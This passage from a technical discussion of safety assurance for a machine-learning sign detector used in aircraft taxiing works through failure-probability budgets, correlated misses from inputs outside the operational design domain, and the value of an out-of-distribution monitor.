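Pai's aircraft example starts from such a target, a probability below 0.0002 of missing a No Entry sign during a taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If misses were independent, the system would meet the target with a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which by the same calculation gives a failure probability of about 0.00005.

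Inputs from outside the ODD can make this calculation wrong because they come in groups. Suppose one taxi operation in 1,000 happens in conditions where the detector misses the sign in every image. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, still well below 12.4%, but the probability of missing a sign rises to about 0.00105, more than five times the limit. Without a monitor, the system could meet its target only if such operations were rarer than about one in 6,700. If a monitor recognised 95% of them and alerted the crew, the probability would fall to about 0.0001, within the limit.

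Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements. The tests that verify those requirements have to use realistic sequences. Pai also requires the system architecture to keep inputs from outside the ODD away from the detector. Even then, the miss rate can change when the input distribution drifts, so the analysis should also consider how long the distribution is likely to remain stable.

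Pai proposes including abnormal and extreme inputs in the definition of the ODD and in its input distribution, instead of treating robustness as a separate matter. This moves them from π to λ_in in the accounting above. If images blurred by a dirty lens are part of the ODD, for example, the developer has to test the classifier on them, and its errors count against the claimed failure rate. If they are outside the ODD, the claim about the classifier can stay the same however often the lens gets dirty, and the monitor and its fallback have to handle the blurred images.
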